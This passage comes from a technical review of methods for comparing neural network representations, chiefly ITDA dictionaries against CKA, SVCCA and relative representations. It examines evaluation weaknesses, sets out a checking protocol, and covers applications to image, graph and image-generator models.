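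The table has no error bars, and the 480 matches are weaker evidence than they seem because they all come from five models. One unusual training run would affect eight of the 20 pairs. If the anchors are random, as in Moschella and colleagues' original method, another draw would also change the score for relative representations. I would treat the two methods as tied on GPT-2 small and ITDA as probably better on GPT-2 medium.

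Leask and colleagues could roughly estimate the uncertainty with little work by applying the jackknife to their existing dictionaries. Kornblith and colleagues used this method, which recomputes a result with one network left out at a time, to check which scores differed reliably from the best. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) compares SAEs using a bootstrap, which resamples the evaluation documents many times to see how much the result varies. For ITDA, resampling the prompts would mean rebuilding every dictionary each time.

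The formula that Leask and colleagues print for the accuracy is

(1 / (M²(n + 1))) Σ_{m, m′} Σᵢ 1[argmaxⱼ S(mᵢ, m′ⱼ) = i],

where M is the number of models, i runs from 0 to n, and the bracket counts 1 for a correct match. Read literally, the first sum includes each model paired with itself, which makes five of the 25 pairs. Every layer would match itself in those pairs, so no method could score below 0.20. Linear regression scored 0.16 and 0.07, so Leask and colleagues apparently left the self-pairs out. They must also have divided by the number of remaining pairs, because dividing by M² would have capped the accuracy at 0.80.

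If the other methods' accuracies include self-pairs, the correction would be small. ITDA's accuracy on GPT-2 small would fall from 0.88 to 0.85 and linear CKA's from 0.69 to 0.61, and the order of the methods would stay the same. Anyone repeating the test should check how the released code counts self-pairs.

A bigger concern is which methods ITDA was compared with. Leask and colleagues call its result the state of the art, but their table omits both plain CCA and CKA with a distance-based kernel. These two measures scored best in the residual stream of Kornblith and colleagues' transformers, with accuracies of 95 and 98%, compared with 74% for linear CKA. Those were translation models with 12 sublayers, so the figures don't carry over to GPT-2, but they show that linear CKA is a weak baseline in this setting.

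The paper is also unclear about what the row for relative representations measures. It describes the method in one passage as computing cosines to a fixed random set of anchors, and in another as assigning each activation to its nearest anchor. The second version would discard most of the cosines. Centring the activations before taking cosines might improve this baseline.

### The cost of the score

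Building one dictionary for GPT-2 small took 8 minutes on average. Leask and colleagues compare this with two to eight hours for an SAE on similar hardware. The 60 dictionaries for five small models therefore took about 8 hours, whereas 60 SAEs would have taken 120 to 480 hours.

The saving matters if a researcher also wants to interpret the layers. For a similarity score alone, the relevant alternatives are CKA and SVCCA, which need no dictionary. ITDA has one advantage over them because its computationally heavy step runs once per layer rather than once per pair of layers. Comparing all the layers of five small models with one another takes 1,440 scores, and once the dictionaries exist, each score only requires counting shared labels.

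### Comparing whole models

To compare whole models, Leask and colleagues combine the dictionaries from all of a model's layers into one set and compute the Jaccard similarity between two models' sets. Two copies of the same architecture scored between 0.56 and 0.59, and a GPT-2 small paired with a GPT-2 medium scored 0.46 or 0.47. If the sets were the same size, copies would share 72 to 74% of their labels, and models of different sizes would share 63 to 64%.

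The two ranges don't overlap, so the score separated the architectures in every pair. But this is an easy task, since the two models can be told apart by counting their layers. GPT-2 medium also contributes twice as many dictionaries to its union. If its union is larger, that alone lowers the score between architectures, because a small set can't cover a large one. The result doesn't show whether the score could detect subtler differences between two models of the same size.

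There is no rival score for this test either. Leask and colleagues point out that using CKA or SVCCA would mean joining the activations from every layer into one vector, with 24,576 numbers per token for GPT-2 medium. They say this would add substantial training cost. That objection has some force for SVCCA, but much less for linear CKA. The dot product of two joined vectors is the sum of the dot products at each layer, so

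XXᵀ = X₁X₁ᵀ + X₂X₂ᵀ + … + X₂₄X₂₄ᵀ,

where X₁ to X₂₄ are the centred activations of the 24 layers. A researcher can add up the 24 tables of dot products and never form the long vectors. With 10,000 tokens, the finished table has 100 million entries, which an ordinary computer can hold.

### Which layers settle during training

Comparing a network with its own earlier versions can show which layers stop changing first. In 2017, Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA to find that the early layers of two image networks stopped changing before the later ones. Martinez and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2024 with CKA on the Pythia models, whose developers published checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training).

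Leask and colleagues did the same with ITDA on the Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. They built dictionaries for every layer except the last, using checkpoints 10,000 training steps apart, and computed the Jaccard similarity between each checkpoint's dictionary and the final checkpoint's.

During the last third of training, the similarity reached 1 for the first two layers but for no others. At the last checkpoint before the end, the similarity fell steadily from the earlier layers to the later ones. This order agrees with the older findings, which is some evidence that the Jaccard score tracks real change.

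A similarity of 1 means that both dictionaries contain the same prompts and positions, but the activations may still be changing. Rotating all of a layer's activations would leave every label unchanged, and so would small changes that don't push any input's error across the threshold. The checkpoints come from a single training run, so their coordinates may still correspond. Researchers could therefore compare an input's activations at two checkpoints directly to check whether the first two layers have stopped changing.

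The early layers' dictionaries might also be stable simply because they amount to lists of distinctive tokens. Near the start of a transformer, an activation depends mostly on the current token rather than the text before it, so these dictionaries could settle as soon as the model's token vectors are roughly in place. Looking at the labels would help to check this, since many of them should then differ only in the token.

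### What the layer-matching test leaves open

The test assumes that layers at the same depth do the same job in every copy. The intuition, given in *ContraSim* (2023), is that each layer captures different information about the input. This assumption is less reliable for transformers, because each layer only adds to the residual stream and neighbouring layers hold much the same vector. If one copy of GPT-2 carries out a step in layer 6 and another copy in layer 7, a score that pairs those two layers is right, but the test counts it as an error. The accuracy also counts a miss by one layer the same as a miss by ten. Reporting the average distance between the chosen layer and the expected one would fix this second problem.

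In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) benchmarked 24 similarity measures on 14 network architectures and seven datasets. They cite the layer-matching test as one whose validity depends on how researchers group the networks or layers, and they say such groupings need clear justification. Their own benchmark compares layers within a single network rather than matching them across networks. It requires similarity to fall with distance, so that layers 2 and 9, for example, are no more alike than layers 4 and 6. They acknowledge that skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged and make up the residual stream, could break even this weaker assumption, and they adjusted their experiments to allow for it.

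Measures that do well at ordering layers often don't do well on ReSi's five other tests. The table gives results for BERT on a dataset of film reviews. PWCCA is a variant of CCA that gives more weight to directions that account for more of the activations.

| Measure | Orders layers by distance | Tracks differences in predictions | Detects training on random labels | Detects reliance on planted shortcuts |
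|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 1.00 | −0.32 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| SVCCA | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Linear CKA | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Nearest-neighbour Jaccard | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

The first two columns are rank correlations. The last two measure how well the score separates pairs of models trained the same way from pairs trained differently, with 1 meaning perfect separation. For the shortcuts, the researchers added a clue to the training texts that gave away the right answer to varying degrees.

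PWCCA orders BERT's layers perfectly, but it has the lowest score of the four measures in both of the last two columns. It even gives higher similarity scores to models whose predictions differ more. A researcher who chose a measure by the layer test alone would have picked the worst one for the other tasks. Over all of ReSi's tests, linear CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image networks and eleventh for graph networks. SVCCA didn't stand out in any domain, and no measure did well everywhere.

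ReSi provides little direct evidence about ITDA. Its 24 measures include neither dictionary overlap nor relative representations. All its tests except the one on layer order use activations from the final hidden layer. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) explains that these activations feed directly into the classifier, which ties the tests based on predictions to the model's behaviour. Leask and colleagues' scores cover every layer, and a measure could work well in the middle of a network but badly at the end.

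Layer matching also tests only half of what we want from a score. It checks that differences between random starts don't obscure differences between layers. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* calls this specificity and found that CKA has it. CKA could distinguish layer 7 of a different network from layers 4 and 10 of the same network, whereas changing the network affected PWCCA more than even large changes in depth did. But the same study found CKA insensitive to the loss of most principal components. A score can therefore match layers well while missing large changes within a layer, and nobody has tested whether the Jaccard score has this problem.

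Even a sensitive score may miss differences in how networks use their inputs. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* warns that two networks can produce similar representations while relying on different features of an image, so researchers overestimate how similar the networks are.

Some of these gaps need other kinds of test. *ContraSim* adds a test that checks whether a similarity measure gives a higher score to the representations of a sentence and its translation than to those of the sentence and a random one. This test could work with relative representations if the anchors were parallel, but ITDA would first need a rule for pairing tokens across languages to count shared labels.

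Tuning is another concern. The earlier survey by Klabunde and colleagues collects layer-matching results from several papers, and for one paper it ranks the methods using the settings that the original researchers found worked best. A fair comparison would choose ITDA's settings on one set of models and measure its accuracy on another.

No independent team appears to have published a replication of the GPT-2 result, or a layer-matching test of ITDA on a newer language model. Shabalin and colleagues used ITDA dictionaries on image generators but didn't repeat this test. One obstacle is that the test needs several copies of a model trained from different starting weights, and developers of large models rarely train more than one. The test could use smaller models instead. ReSi used 25 published copies of BERT that differ only in their random seed, which would give 600 ordered pairs instead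 of 20.

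## When the scores mislead and how to check them

The Jaccard similarity of two ITDA dictionaries depends on how researchers build the dictionaries as well as on the networks. A careless set-up can make a network look different from itself or two unrelated networks look alike. Some of these errors have counterparts in CKA and neighbour overlap. Most checks only require building a few more dictionaries, which takes minutes for a small model.

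### The order of the inputs

The dictionary ITDA builds depends on the order in which the activations arrive. In the four-activation example, with one atom per code and a threshold of 0.25, the order A, B, C, D gave the dictionary {A, B, D}. If C comes first, ITDA skips A and B because C reconstructs them with squared errors of only 0.08 and 0.12, but it adds D, which has an error of 0.92. The resulting dictionary, {C, D}, shares one of four distinct labels with {A, B, D}, so two dictionaries built from the same network have a Jaccard similarity of 0.25.

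In 8 of the 24 possible orders, C comes before both A and B, and the result is {C, D}. The other 16 orders give {A, B, D}. Two runs on this network in independently shuffled orders would have an average similarity of 0.67, although the correct value is 1.

Using the same order for every network removes most of this error, but the score still depends somewhat on the arbitrary choice of order. The two networks compared in the previous section scored 0.5 in the order A, B, C, D. Across all shared orders, they score 0.5 in two-thirds and 0.67 in the rest.

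Leask and colleagues suspect that data order "could be very important" for language models, but they don't report testing this. Text makes the problem worse because tokens from the same passage arrive together, so the first passages can fill the dictionary with similar atoms. Researchers can shuffle stored activations by token instead of by prompt, which spreads each passage over the run. Repeating the comparison with several shuffled orders, using the same order for all the networks each time, gives an average score and a range.

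### Scale

ITDA uses a fixed error threshold, so the size of a network's activations affects which ones it stores. Doubling every activation in the example raises the error for C from 0.08 to 0.31, which is above the threshold, so the dictionary becomes {A, B, C, D}. Its similarity to the original dictionary is 0.75, even though the activations are arranged as before.

Measuring the error relative to the variance, as Shabalin and colleagues do, fixes this problem. The variance of the four activations, their average squared distance from their mean, is 0.303, so a threshold of 0.25 is about 83% of it. Doubling the activations raises the variance to 1.21, and the same percentage gives a threshold of 1. The errors are now 1.44 for B, 0.31 for C and 2.56 for D, which gives {A, B, D} again.

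A scale mismatch usually shows up as a difference in dictionary size, as it does here, with three atoms against four.

### Dictionary size

The Jaccard similarity of two sets can't exceed the size of the smaller set divided by the size of the larger. Dictionaries of 10,000 and 20,000 atoms therefore can't score above 0.5, even if the larger one contains every label in the smaller one.

Cropping the larger dictionary doesn't solve this. Suppose a dictionary of 20,000 labels contains all 10,000 labels from a smaller one, spread evenly through the order in which ITDA added them. Cropping it to its first 10,000 labels keeps only about 5,000 of the shared ones, so the similarity falls from 0.5 to 5,000 / 15,000, or 0.33. Raising the threshold for the larger dictionary until the sizes match is better, although the two networks then have to meet different error standards. Researchers can also report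 the share of the smaller dictionary's labels that the larger one contains, which is 100% in this example before cropping.

A difference in the size of their label sets could alone explain the published difference between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. Suppose GPT-2 small shares 73% of its labels with GPT-2 medium, about the share estimated earlier for two copies of one architecture. If GPT-2 medium's set is 30% larger, the score is 0.465, in the middle of the published range for different architectures. GPT-2 medium has twice as many layers, so its set could easily be that large.

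Differences in dictionary size could also have helped ITDA in the layer-matching test. Activations in the residual stream usually grow with depth. If Leask and colleagues used one absolute threshold for all layers, later layers would tend to have larger dictionaries. Layers at the same depth would then score higher partly because their dictionaries were the same size. One could check this by matching layers by dictionary size alone and seeing how often that finds the right layer.

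### Overlap by chance

Two dictionaries share some labels even if the selection has nothing to do with the networks. Suppose we draw two random sets of n labels from a pool of N. Each label in the first set has a probability of n/N of being in the second, so the sets share n²/N labels on average. Their union has about 2n − n²/N labels, so the expected similarity is about

J ≈ (n²/N) / (2n − n²/N) = n / (2N − n).

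| Share of the pool in each dictionary | Jaccard similarity expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 1.8% | 0.009 |
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 25% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.33 |
| 75% | 0.60 |

The first row covers dictionaries of 18,000 labels, roughly the size of the Llama dictionary, drawn from a pool of a million. A score of 0.4 would be far above chance for dictionaries of that size but only slightly above chance for dictionaries that each hold half the pool.

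The published similarity scores come from GPT-2 models, and Leask and colleagues don't report the dictionary sizes or the number of activations behind them. We therefore can't calculate how much of the whole-model scores of 0.46 to 0.59 is due to chance. Chance alone would produce scores in that range only if each model's combined set held about 63 to 74% of the pool. If every GPT-2 layer stored 1.8% of its activations, as the Llama layer did, the combined set would hold at most 22% of the pool for GPT-2 small and 43% for GPT-2 medium, and chance would produce a score of at most 0.17 between the two. But the storage rate depends on the threshold and the model, so GPT-2's rate may be quite different.

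The formula also assumes that every token is equally likely to enter a dictionary. Rare words and tokens near the start of a prompt may be hard to rebuild in almost any network, so unrelated networks may select many of the same tokens. Suppose two unrelated networks each take 90% of their 18,000 labels from the same 100,000 distinctive tokens and the rest from the other 900,000. They would share about 2,600 labels and score 0.08, almost nine times the 0.009 expected from uniform sampling.

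An untrained copy of the network gives a better baseline because it has the same architecture and processes the same tokens but has learned nothing from text. If a trained network's dictionary overlaps as much with the untrained copy's as with another trained network's, the score mostly reflects the prompts. The same control is useful for CKA, which can give untrained language models higher scores than trained ones.

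### Calibrating scores against chance

Similarity scores computed from whole activation matrices also have a chance level. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, estimate it by breaking the link between the two networks' inputs:

1. Compute the score s with the inputs correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the rows of one network's activation matrix and compute the score again. Repeat this K times. (Their synthetic tests used K = 200.)
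3. Put the real score and the shuffled scores in order, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 scores.
4. If s exceeds τ, report (s − τ) / (1 − τ) as the calibrated score. Otherwise, report 0.

The calibrated score is still 1 for a perfect match. The method also gives a p-value: (1 + the number of shuffled scores at least as high as s) / (K + 1). With K = 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005.

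The correction matters most for CKA with wide networks and few inputs. Gröger and colleagues show that CKA's chance level is roughly proportional to d/n, where d is the number of coordinates and n the number of inputs. For two unrelated networks whose activations spread evenly in all directions, it works out to about d / (n + d). With 768 coordinates, that is 0.43 for 1,000 inputs and 0.07 for 10,000. Real activations spread less evenly, which changes the chance level, so the shuffles estimate it more reliably than the formula does.

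Two unrelated networks share, on average, a proportion k / (n − 1) of their nearest neighbours, where k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of inputs. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, this is about 0.01, however wide the networks are. But the score depends on the number of inputs. Shi and colleagues point out that adding inputs while keeping k fixed brings the k nearest neighbours closer, so the score reflects finer distinctions. They found that the overlap stayed much steadier in several tests when k grew in proportion to n.

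Choosing the best match among many layers raises the chance level further. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers and two 24-layer networks have 576, so a high score by chance is more likely with the deeper networks. Gröger and colleagues therefore calibrate the maximum score. They apply the same shuffle to every layer of one network, recompute the score for every pair of layers, record the highest, and repeat.

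They applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models. Calibration reduced the correlation between maximum linear CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that the trend in CKA came largely from width and depth, though a correlation of 0.45 is still well above zero.

Shi and colleagues show that calibrating a maximum can reverse a trend. Suppose a small model has a raw score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.40, and a larger model has 0.56 and 0.50. Their calibrated scores are 0.17 and 0.12, so the larger model has the higher raw score but the lower calibrated one. For the LLaMA-1 models, calibration changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared layers at a fixed depth instead of taking the maximum, the trend in calibrated CKA across language models kept its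 sign.

Shuffling is a good test of whether two networks are more similar than chance, but small differences between calibrated scores are hard to interpret when the thresholds differ. Choosing the pair of layers in advance avoids the problem of taking the maximum score across layer pairs.

The same calibration works for ITDA. Randomly reassigning one dictionary's labels across the pool gives the chance level from the formula above. If each dictionary contained half the pool, the chance level would be 0.33, and a score of 0.46 would become (0.46 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 0.19. But tokens from the same passage depend on one another, and Gröger and colleagues say that grouped data needs shuffles that preserve the groups. For language models, one option is to exchange labels only between occurrences of the same token at similar positions, so that the baseline includes overlap due to the choice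 of words.

### Interchangeable contexts

Exact label matching counts some identical activations as mismatches. In Leask and colleagues' Llama dictionary, atom 50 comes from the word "How" at the start of an article. Three prompts that open with "Q: How" all give this atom a coefficient of 4.331. The text up to "How" is the same in all three, so the activations are identical, but their labels would differ because they refer to different prompts.

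Suppose every context in the pool has one interchangeable partner, and two identical networks each store one member of every pair at random. They would share half their labels and score only 0.33. With groups of five interchangeable contexts, the score would be 0.11. Using the same order for both networks prevents much of this mismatch because they process the same member first, but inputs near the error threshold can still lead them to store different members.

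Researchers can match identical contexts by labeling each atom with the text up to and including its token, instead of its prompt number and position. All three "Q: How" activations then have the same label. Near-duplicate contexts need a looser match. If a label appears only in the first network's dictionary, researchers can run the second network on that text and look for a similar atom in the second network's dictionary. This compares two activations from the same network, so it needs no map between networks.

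In the example with the changed order, C has a cosine of 0.96 with A. If we count any pair with a cosine above 0.9 as a match and use each atom only once, {C, D} and {A, B, D} have two matches among three distinct items. Their similarity rises from 0.25 to 0.67.

The matching rule must be stricter than the error threshold used to build the dictionaries. ITDA left an activation out of the second dictionary only if that dictionary could already rebuild it to within the threshold, so a rule no stricter than that would match nearly every label. Looser matching also raises the overlap expected by chance, so the untrained control needs the same rule.

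### Models that split text differently

Labels from two models match only if both models split the text the same way. Even a marker that one model adds at the start of the text shifts every later token by one, so position 5 in one model corresponds to position 6 in the other. Matching tokens by position number would then give a very low score to two networks that process the text in the same way.

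When two models split text into different tokens, a researcher can use character positions to match their activations. Suppose one model splits "unbelievable" into "un" and "believable", and another splits it into "unbel", "iev" and "able". The tokens end after characters 2 and 12 in the first model and after characters 5, 8 and 12 in the second. Both models have processed the same text at character 12, so the researcher can pair their activations there.

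Researchers should restrict the pool to these shared endpoints before building the dictionaries. If they restrict it afterwards, each dictionary may have skipped a shared position because an atom at an unshared position already covered it. The paired activations still come from different tokens, such as "believable" and "able", which probably matters most in early layers.

Another option is to use one activation per sentence, either the last token's or the average over all tokens. This also works for translated sentences. But it loses detail within sentences, and an average hides where in the sentence two models differ. It also makes the pool much smaller. A million tokens in 25-token sentences give only 40,000 activations.

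Leask and colleagues compared only models from the same family, so their results don't show how well ITDA works when the models split text into tokens differently.

### Behaviour that the prompts never evoke

A dictionary describes the network only on the inputs used to build it. Suppose fine-tuning changes only how a model responds to one phrase. If that phrase never appears in the prompts, the dictionaries for the original and fine-tuned models are identical and their similarity is 1.

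Rare behaviour is easy to miss even with a large pool. If the behaviour depends on a phrase that appears in one prompt in 100,000, a sample of 10,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of missing it. Even if the sample includes the phrase, the score may barely change. For example, twenty additional atoms in a dictionary of 18,000 would lower the similarity only from 1 to 0.999.

Leask and colleagues compared ITDA with sparse autoencoders on passages of at most 128 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text. Passages this short can't reveal changes that appear only in long conversations. They also suggest using ITDA to look for increased sycophancy, but for that researchers would need prompts in which users state opinions and ask for the model's view.

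Adding general text won't reliably fix poor coverage. It is better to build separate dictionaries for the kinds of input that matter and read the atom labels that appear in only one network's dictionary. Twenty atoms with such labels would hardly affect the score, but they would stand out in a list of differences.

### Very large activations

In the middle layers of many language models, a few tokens have massive activations, which are values in a few coordinates that are often several orders of magnitude larger than normal (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*). The affected coordinates rise together in almost fixed ratios, so these tokens' activations point in nearly the same direction whatever the text. In Llama 2 7B, an early layer adds the large values, and they remain in the residual stream until the 31st of 32 layers cancels them.

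Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect of massive activations in ten language models. A single direction accounted for 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers, and 97% in GPT-2.

With an absolute threshold, ITDA could fill its dictionary with near-copies of these tokens' activations. Suppose ordinary activations have length 10, massive ones have length 1,000, and the threshold on squared error is 25. If each code uses one atom, ITDA skips an ordinary activation within 30 degrees of a stored atom, but skips a massive one only within 0.3 degrees. Prompts with the same first token give the same first activation, which ITDA needs to store only once. But if first tokens differ, or massive activations also occur later in the text, slight variations could add many atoms.

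Measuring the error relative to the variance can cause the opposite problem. If one direction holds 97% of the variance, the others together hold only 3%, so a threshold of 25% of the total variance is more than eight times their combined variance. Once the dictionary covers the dominant direction, few ordinary activations would have a large enough error to be added to it.

Delisle and Tan found a similar problem in how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders. Their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Their experiments did not include ITDA, and no one seems to have published a test of how massive activations affect its selection.

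Leaving out the first token of each prompt is the simplest remedy, but it doesn't always work. It reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share was still 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Researchers should measure the share again afterward.

If one direction still dominates, researchers can remove it from every activation before building the dictionary. Delisle and Tan did this with sparse autoencoders and added the direction back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of the 50 most important features that reappeared in another training run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Removing the direction should suit ITDA because the direction rotates with the network, so the labels still stay the same under rotation. Shabalin and colleagues instead standardise each coordinate before running ITDA. That also limits the large values, but the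 labels may change when the network is rotated.

Delisle and Tan's figure for GPT-2 may also explain linear CKA's weak result in the layer-matching test. If two layers each have 97% of their variance in one direction and agree perfectly along it, their linear CKA is at least 0.999 even if they have nothing else in common, because linear CKA weights directions by their squared variance. Since massive activations persist through the middle layers, many wrong pairs of layers could score almost as high as the right ones. Repeating the test without the first token would show whether this happened.

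### A checking protocol

The following steps cover these problems for two networks and one layer of each:

1. Run both networks on the same prompts, including prompts that evoke the behaviour of interest. Keep only the positions where both models end a token, and leave out the first token.
2. Check how much of the variance lies in the largest direction. If it still dominates, remove it from both networks' activations.
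3. Set the threshold relative to the remaining variance, and adjust it until the dictionaries have similar sizes. Report the sizes, the thresholds and the number of activations in the pool.
4. Build the dictionaries in at least five shuffled orders, using each order for both networks. Report the average similarity and the range. Also compare each network with itself across orders to see how many of its labels depend on the order.
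5. Build dictionaries for an untrained copy in the same orders. If the trained networks are no more similar to each other than to the untrained copy, the score is not evidence of shared learning.
6. Compute a second score on the same activations, such as neighbour overlap, and calibrate it by shuffling the inputs. If the two scores disagree, look for near-duplicates among the unmatched labels before concluding that the networks differ.

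Five orders require 15 dictionaries for two trained GPT-2 small models and one untrained copy. At the 8 minutes per dictionary that Leask and colleagues report, this takes about two hours, plus time to tune the thresholds.

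## Using the methods on images, graphs and image generators

Anchors and dictionaries work for any inputs that all the networks can process, so researchers have also used them on networks for images, graphs and games. Only the labels change from one type of input to another. Experiments support anchors in several of these settings, but there is much less evidence for ITDA outside language.

### What replaces the prompt and token position

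Some image networks turn a whole picture into one vector, so the label only needs to identify the picture. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and keeps a vector for each, so the label must also include the patch's position. Attention mixes information from the other patches into each vector, so identical patches of sky in different pictures have different activations and need separate labels.

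The activations of two vision transformers with different patch sizes don't match one to one, just as with two language models that split text differently. A 224 × 224 pixel image gives 14 × 14 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, but 7 × 7 patches of 32 × 32 pixels. Each large patch covers four small ones, so a researcher could average the activations of those four. Another option is to use one vector per image.

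A graph network keeps a vector for each node and updates it using the vectors of neighbouring nodes. The node serves as the label for its activation, but only within one fixed graph, because adding a link can change the activation.

| Setting | Label | What both networks must receive |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Prompt and token position | The same text |
| Image network, one vector per picture | Picture | The same picture |
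| Vision transformer | Picture and patch position | The same picture, cut the same way |
| Image generator | Text description, starting noise, step and patch position | The same description and noise |
| Graph network | Node | The same graph |
| Game-playing agent | State of the game | The same moment, perhaps in different colours |
| Image network and text network | Photograph–caption pair | One half of the pair each |

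Maiorca also applies anchors to brain scans of different people, where the label is the stimulus that all of them received.

### Stitching image networks

Moschella and colleagues trained autoencoders on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and two sets of small photographs, with five copies for each set from different random starts. The encoder compresses a picture into a code, and the decoder redraws the picture from a list of the code's similarities to 500 anchors. They then stitched encoders to decoders from other runs without further training. They also tested variational autoencoders, whose training pushes the codes towards a standard distribution. The table gives the mean squared error of the redrawn pictures, averaged over the four sets.

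| Network | Coordinates | Decoder from the same run | Decoder from another run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | Raw | 1.6 | 100.6 |
| Autoencoder | Relative | 2.8 | 8.2 |
| Variational autoencoder | Raw | 2.8 | 91.3 |
| Variational autoencoder | Relative | 5.2 | 15.0 |

Relative representations lowered the stitching error by a factor of 12 for ordinary autoencoders and 6 for variational ones. The paper claims a reduction of up to two orders of magnitude, but the largest reduction it reports is a factor of 35, for ordinary autoencoders on digits. It also calls the stitched pictures almost indistinguishable from the unstitched ones, although stitching roughly triples the error.

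Even without stitching, relative coordinates raised the error by more than 75%. This may be partly because cosines discard the length of each activation, which a decoder could use to redraw details. The loss was much smaller for the image classifiers that Moschella and colleagues trained with relative representations. F1 fell by less than 0.2 points on three of the four datasets and by 2.2 points on CIFAR-100.

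They also stitched classifiers onto the four pretrained image networks described earlier, RexNet and three vision transformers. They used CIFAR-100, whose photographs are labelled with both 20 broad and 100 fine classes, and ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The table below shows the classifiers' F1 scores, averaged over all the pairings. Every classifier uses relative representations.

| Task | Classes | Classifier trained on the same network | Classifier trained on another network |
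|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, broad classes | 20 | 87.9 | 74.5 |
| CIFAR-100, fine classes | 100 | 81.7 | 60.7 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 77.4 | 46.5 |

Switching networks lowers the score by 13 points with 20 classes, 21 with 100 and 31 with 1,000. The first two rows use the same photographs, so the difference comes from the finer classes. The lists from two networks are similar enough to separate vehicles from flowers, but they match less well on finer distinctions. This fits the low mean reciprocal rank, about 0.3, in the image version of the word-vector experiment.

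These scores are still far better than those for raw activations, which were near chance for the two equal-width networks tested. Learned anchors with whitening later made up most of the drop in score on the 20-class task.

### Similarity and accuracy on a citation graph

Moschella and colleagues also tested whether a network's similarity to a good network predicts its accuracy. They used Cora, a graph of scientific papers linked by citations, where the task is to sort each paper into one of seven classes. Cora is usually used for document classification and citation prediction (Moschella, 2024, *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks*).

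They trained a reference network for 500 passes through the data. They then trained about 2,000 others for 10, 30 or 50 passes, varying the random seed, the number of layers, the learning rate and other settings. (The settings they list give 1,920 combinations.) All these networks trained on raw activations. After training, they computed relative representations of the nodes using the same 300 randomly chosen anchors, and scored each network's similarity to the reference by the average cosine between the two networks' relative representations.

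The more accurate networks tended to be more similar to the reference. Moschella and colleagues report a mean correlation of 0.955 over all models, next to a plot of the relationship over time. A single correlation across 2,000 networks would not need averaging, so they may have calculated a correlation for each network over the course of its training and averaged the results.

Such an average would say little about which of two finished networks is better. Suppose two networks develop like this:

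| | Similarity at three checkpoints | Accuracy at the same checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Network P | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 |
| Network Q | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 |

Similarity and accuracy are perfectly correlated within each network, so the mean correlation is 1. But Q ends up more similar to the reference than P does, and less accurate.

The researchers calculated the figure of 0.955 after removing every network whose best validation accuracy was below 0.5. If the figure is an average of correlations over time, this filter probably raises it, because a network that never learns has nearly constant accuracy and its correlation is mostly noise. If it is a single correlation across networks, the filter could raise or lower it. Narrowing the range of accuracies usually lowers a correlation, but the filter would also remove any network that resembled the reference without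 being accurate, which would raise it.

In both cases, the claim covers only networks that learn the task reasonably well. A researcher needs labelled data to filter out the others, which weakens the most attractive use of the score, estimating accuracy without labelled data. Moschella and colleagues don't report how many networks they removed or what the correlation was before removing them.

Training time is another possible explanation. The reference network trained at least ten times as long as any other, and both accuracy and similarity to the reference probably rise with training. A stricter test would compare networks trained for equally long, or check whether similarity predicts accuracy among networks with accuracies between, say, 0.80 and 0.85.

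The similarity score is also differentiable, so training can adjust a network's weights to raise it. Moschella and colleagues suggest using it to train a student network to match a teacher without labelled data, but did not test this.

### ITDA on an image generator

Shabalin and colleagues applied ITDA and sparse autoencoders to FLUX.1, a transformer with 12 billion parameters that turns a text description and random noise into an image. They used the Schnell version, which can produce an image in one step, to generate images of 256 × 256 pixels. They read the residual stream at several layers, mostly at one about halfway through the model's parameters.

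The activations were strongly anisotropic, with a few dozen principal components holding most of the variance. The researchers consider this unusual compared with text models. SAEs trained on these activations explained more than 60% of the variance, but over 99% of their features were dead (they hardly ever activated), which left fewer than 1,000 in use. Whitening the activations before training reduced the share of dead features to below 30%.

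For ITDA, Shabalin and colleagues standardised each coordinate without the rotation to principal components used in full whitening. For SAEs, this worked about as well as full whitening, probably because the dominant directions in FLUX.1 lie along individual coordinates, so rescaling each coordinate removes most of the unevenness. The researchers don't know what these coordinates represent, but suggest they may represent the noise in the image or the position of the patch.

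At similar dictionary sizes, ITDA generally reconstructed activations better than the SAEs did.

This comparison uses a more lenient measure than the fraction of variance unexplained, which ITDA used to select atoms. The formula, as printed, is based on the squared correlation between the original and the reconstruction in each coordinate, so it ignores errors of scale. A reconstruction half the size of the original would correlate perfectly with it but leave 25% of the variance unexplained. The paper also compares the methods across layers by unexplained variance, which penalises such errors.

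To test whether the features were interpretable, the researchers used the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash in two roles:

1. As the explainer, it looked at pictures that activated a feature strongly, with the active areas marked in blue, and described what they had in common.
2. As the judge, it looked at one marked picture at a time and rated how well the description fitted.

ITDA and the SAEs scored about the same, using dictionaries of 64,000 entries with 64 entries active at a time. Both generally scored higher than the model's own MLP neurons, though a few neurons scored extremely well.

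When the researchers inspected the features themselves, they found a difference that the scores did not show. ITDA features typically captured colours, textures or regions of the picture, whereas SAE features captured more concrete objects, such as hats and faces. SAE features also covered more of the relevant pixels. An artist who wants to add a hat would therefore probably find the SAE more useful. Shabalin and colleagues tested only SAE features for steering the generator.

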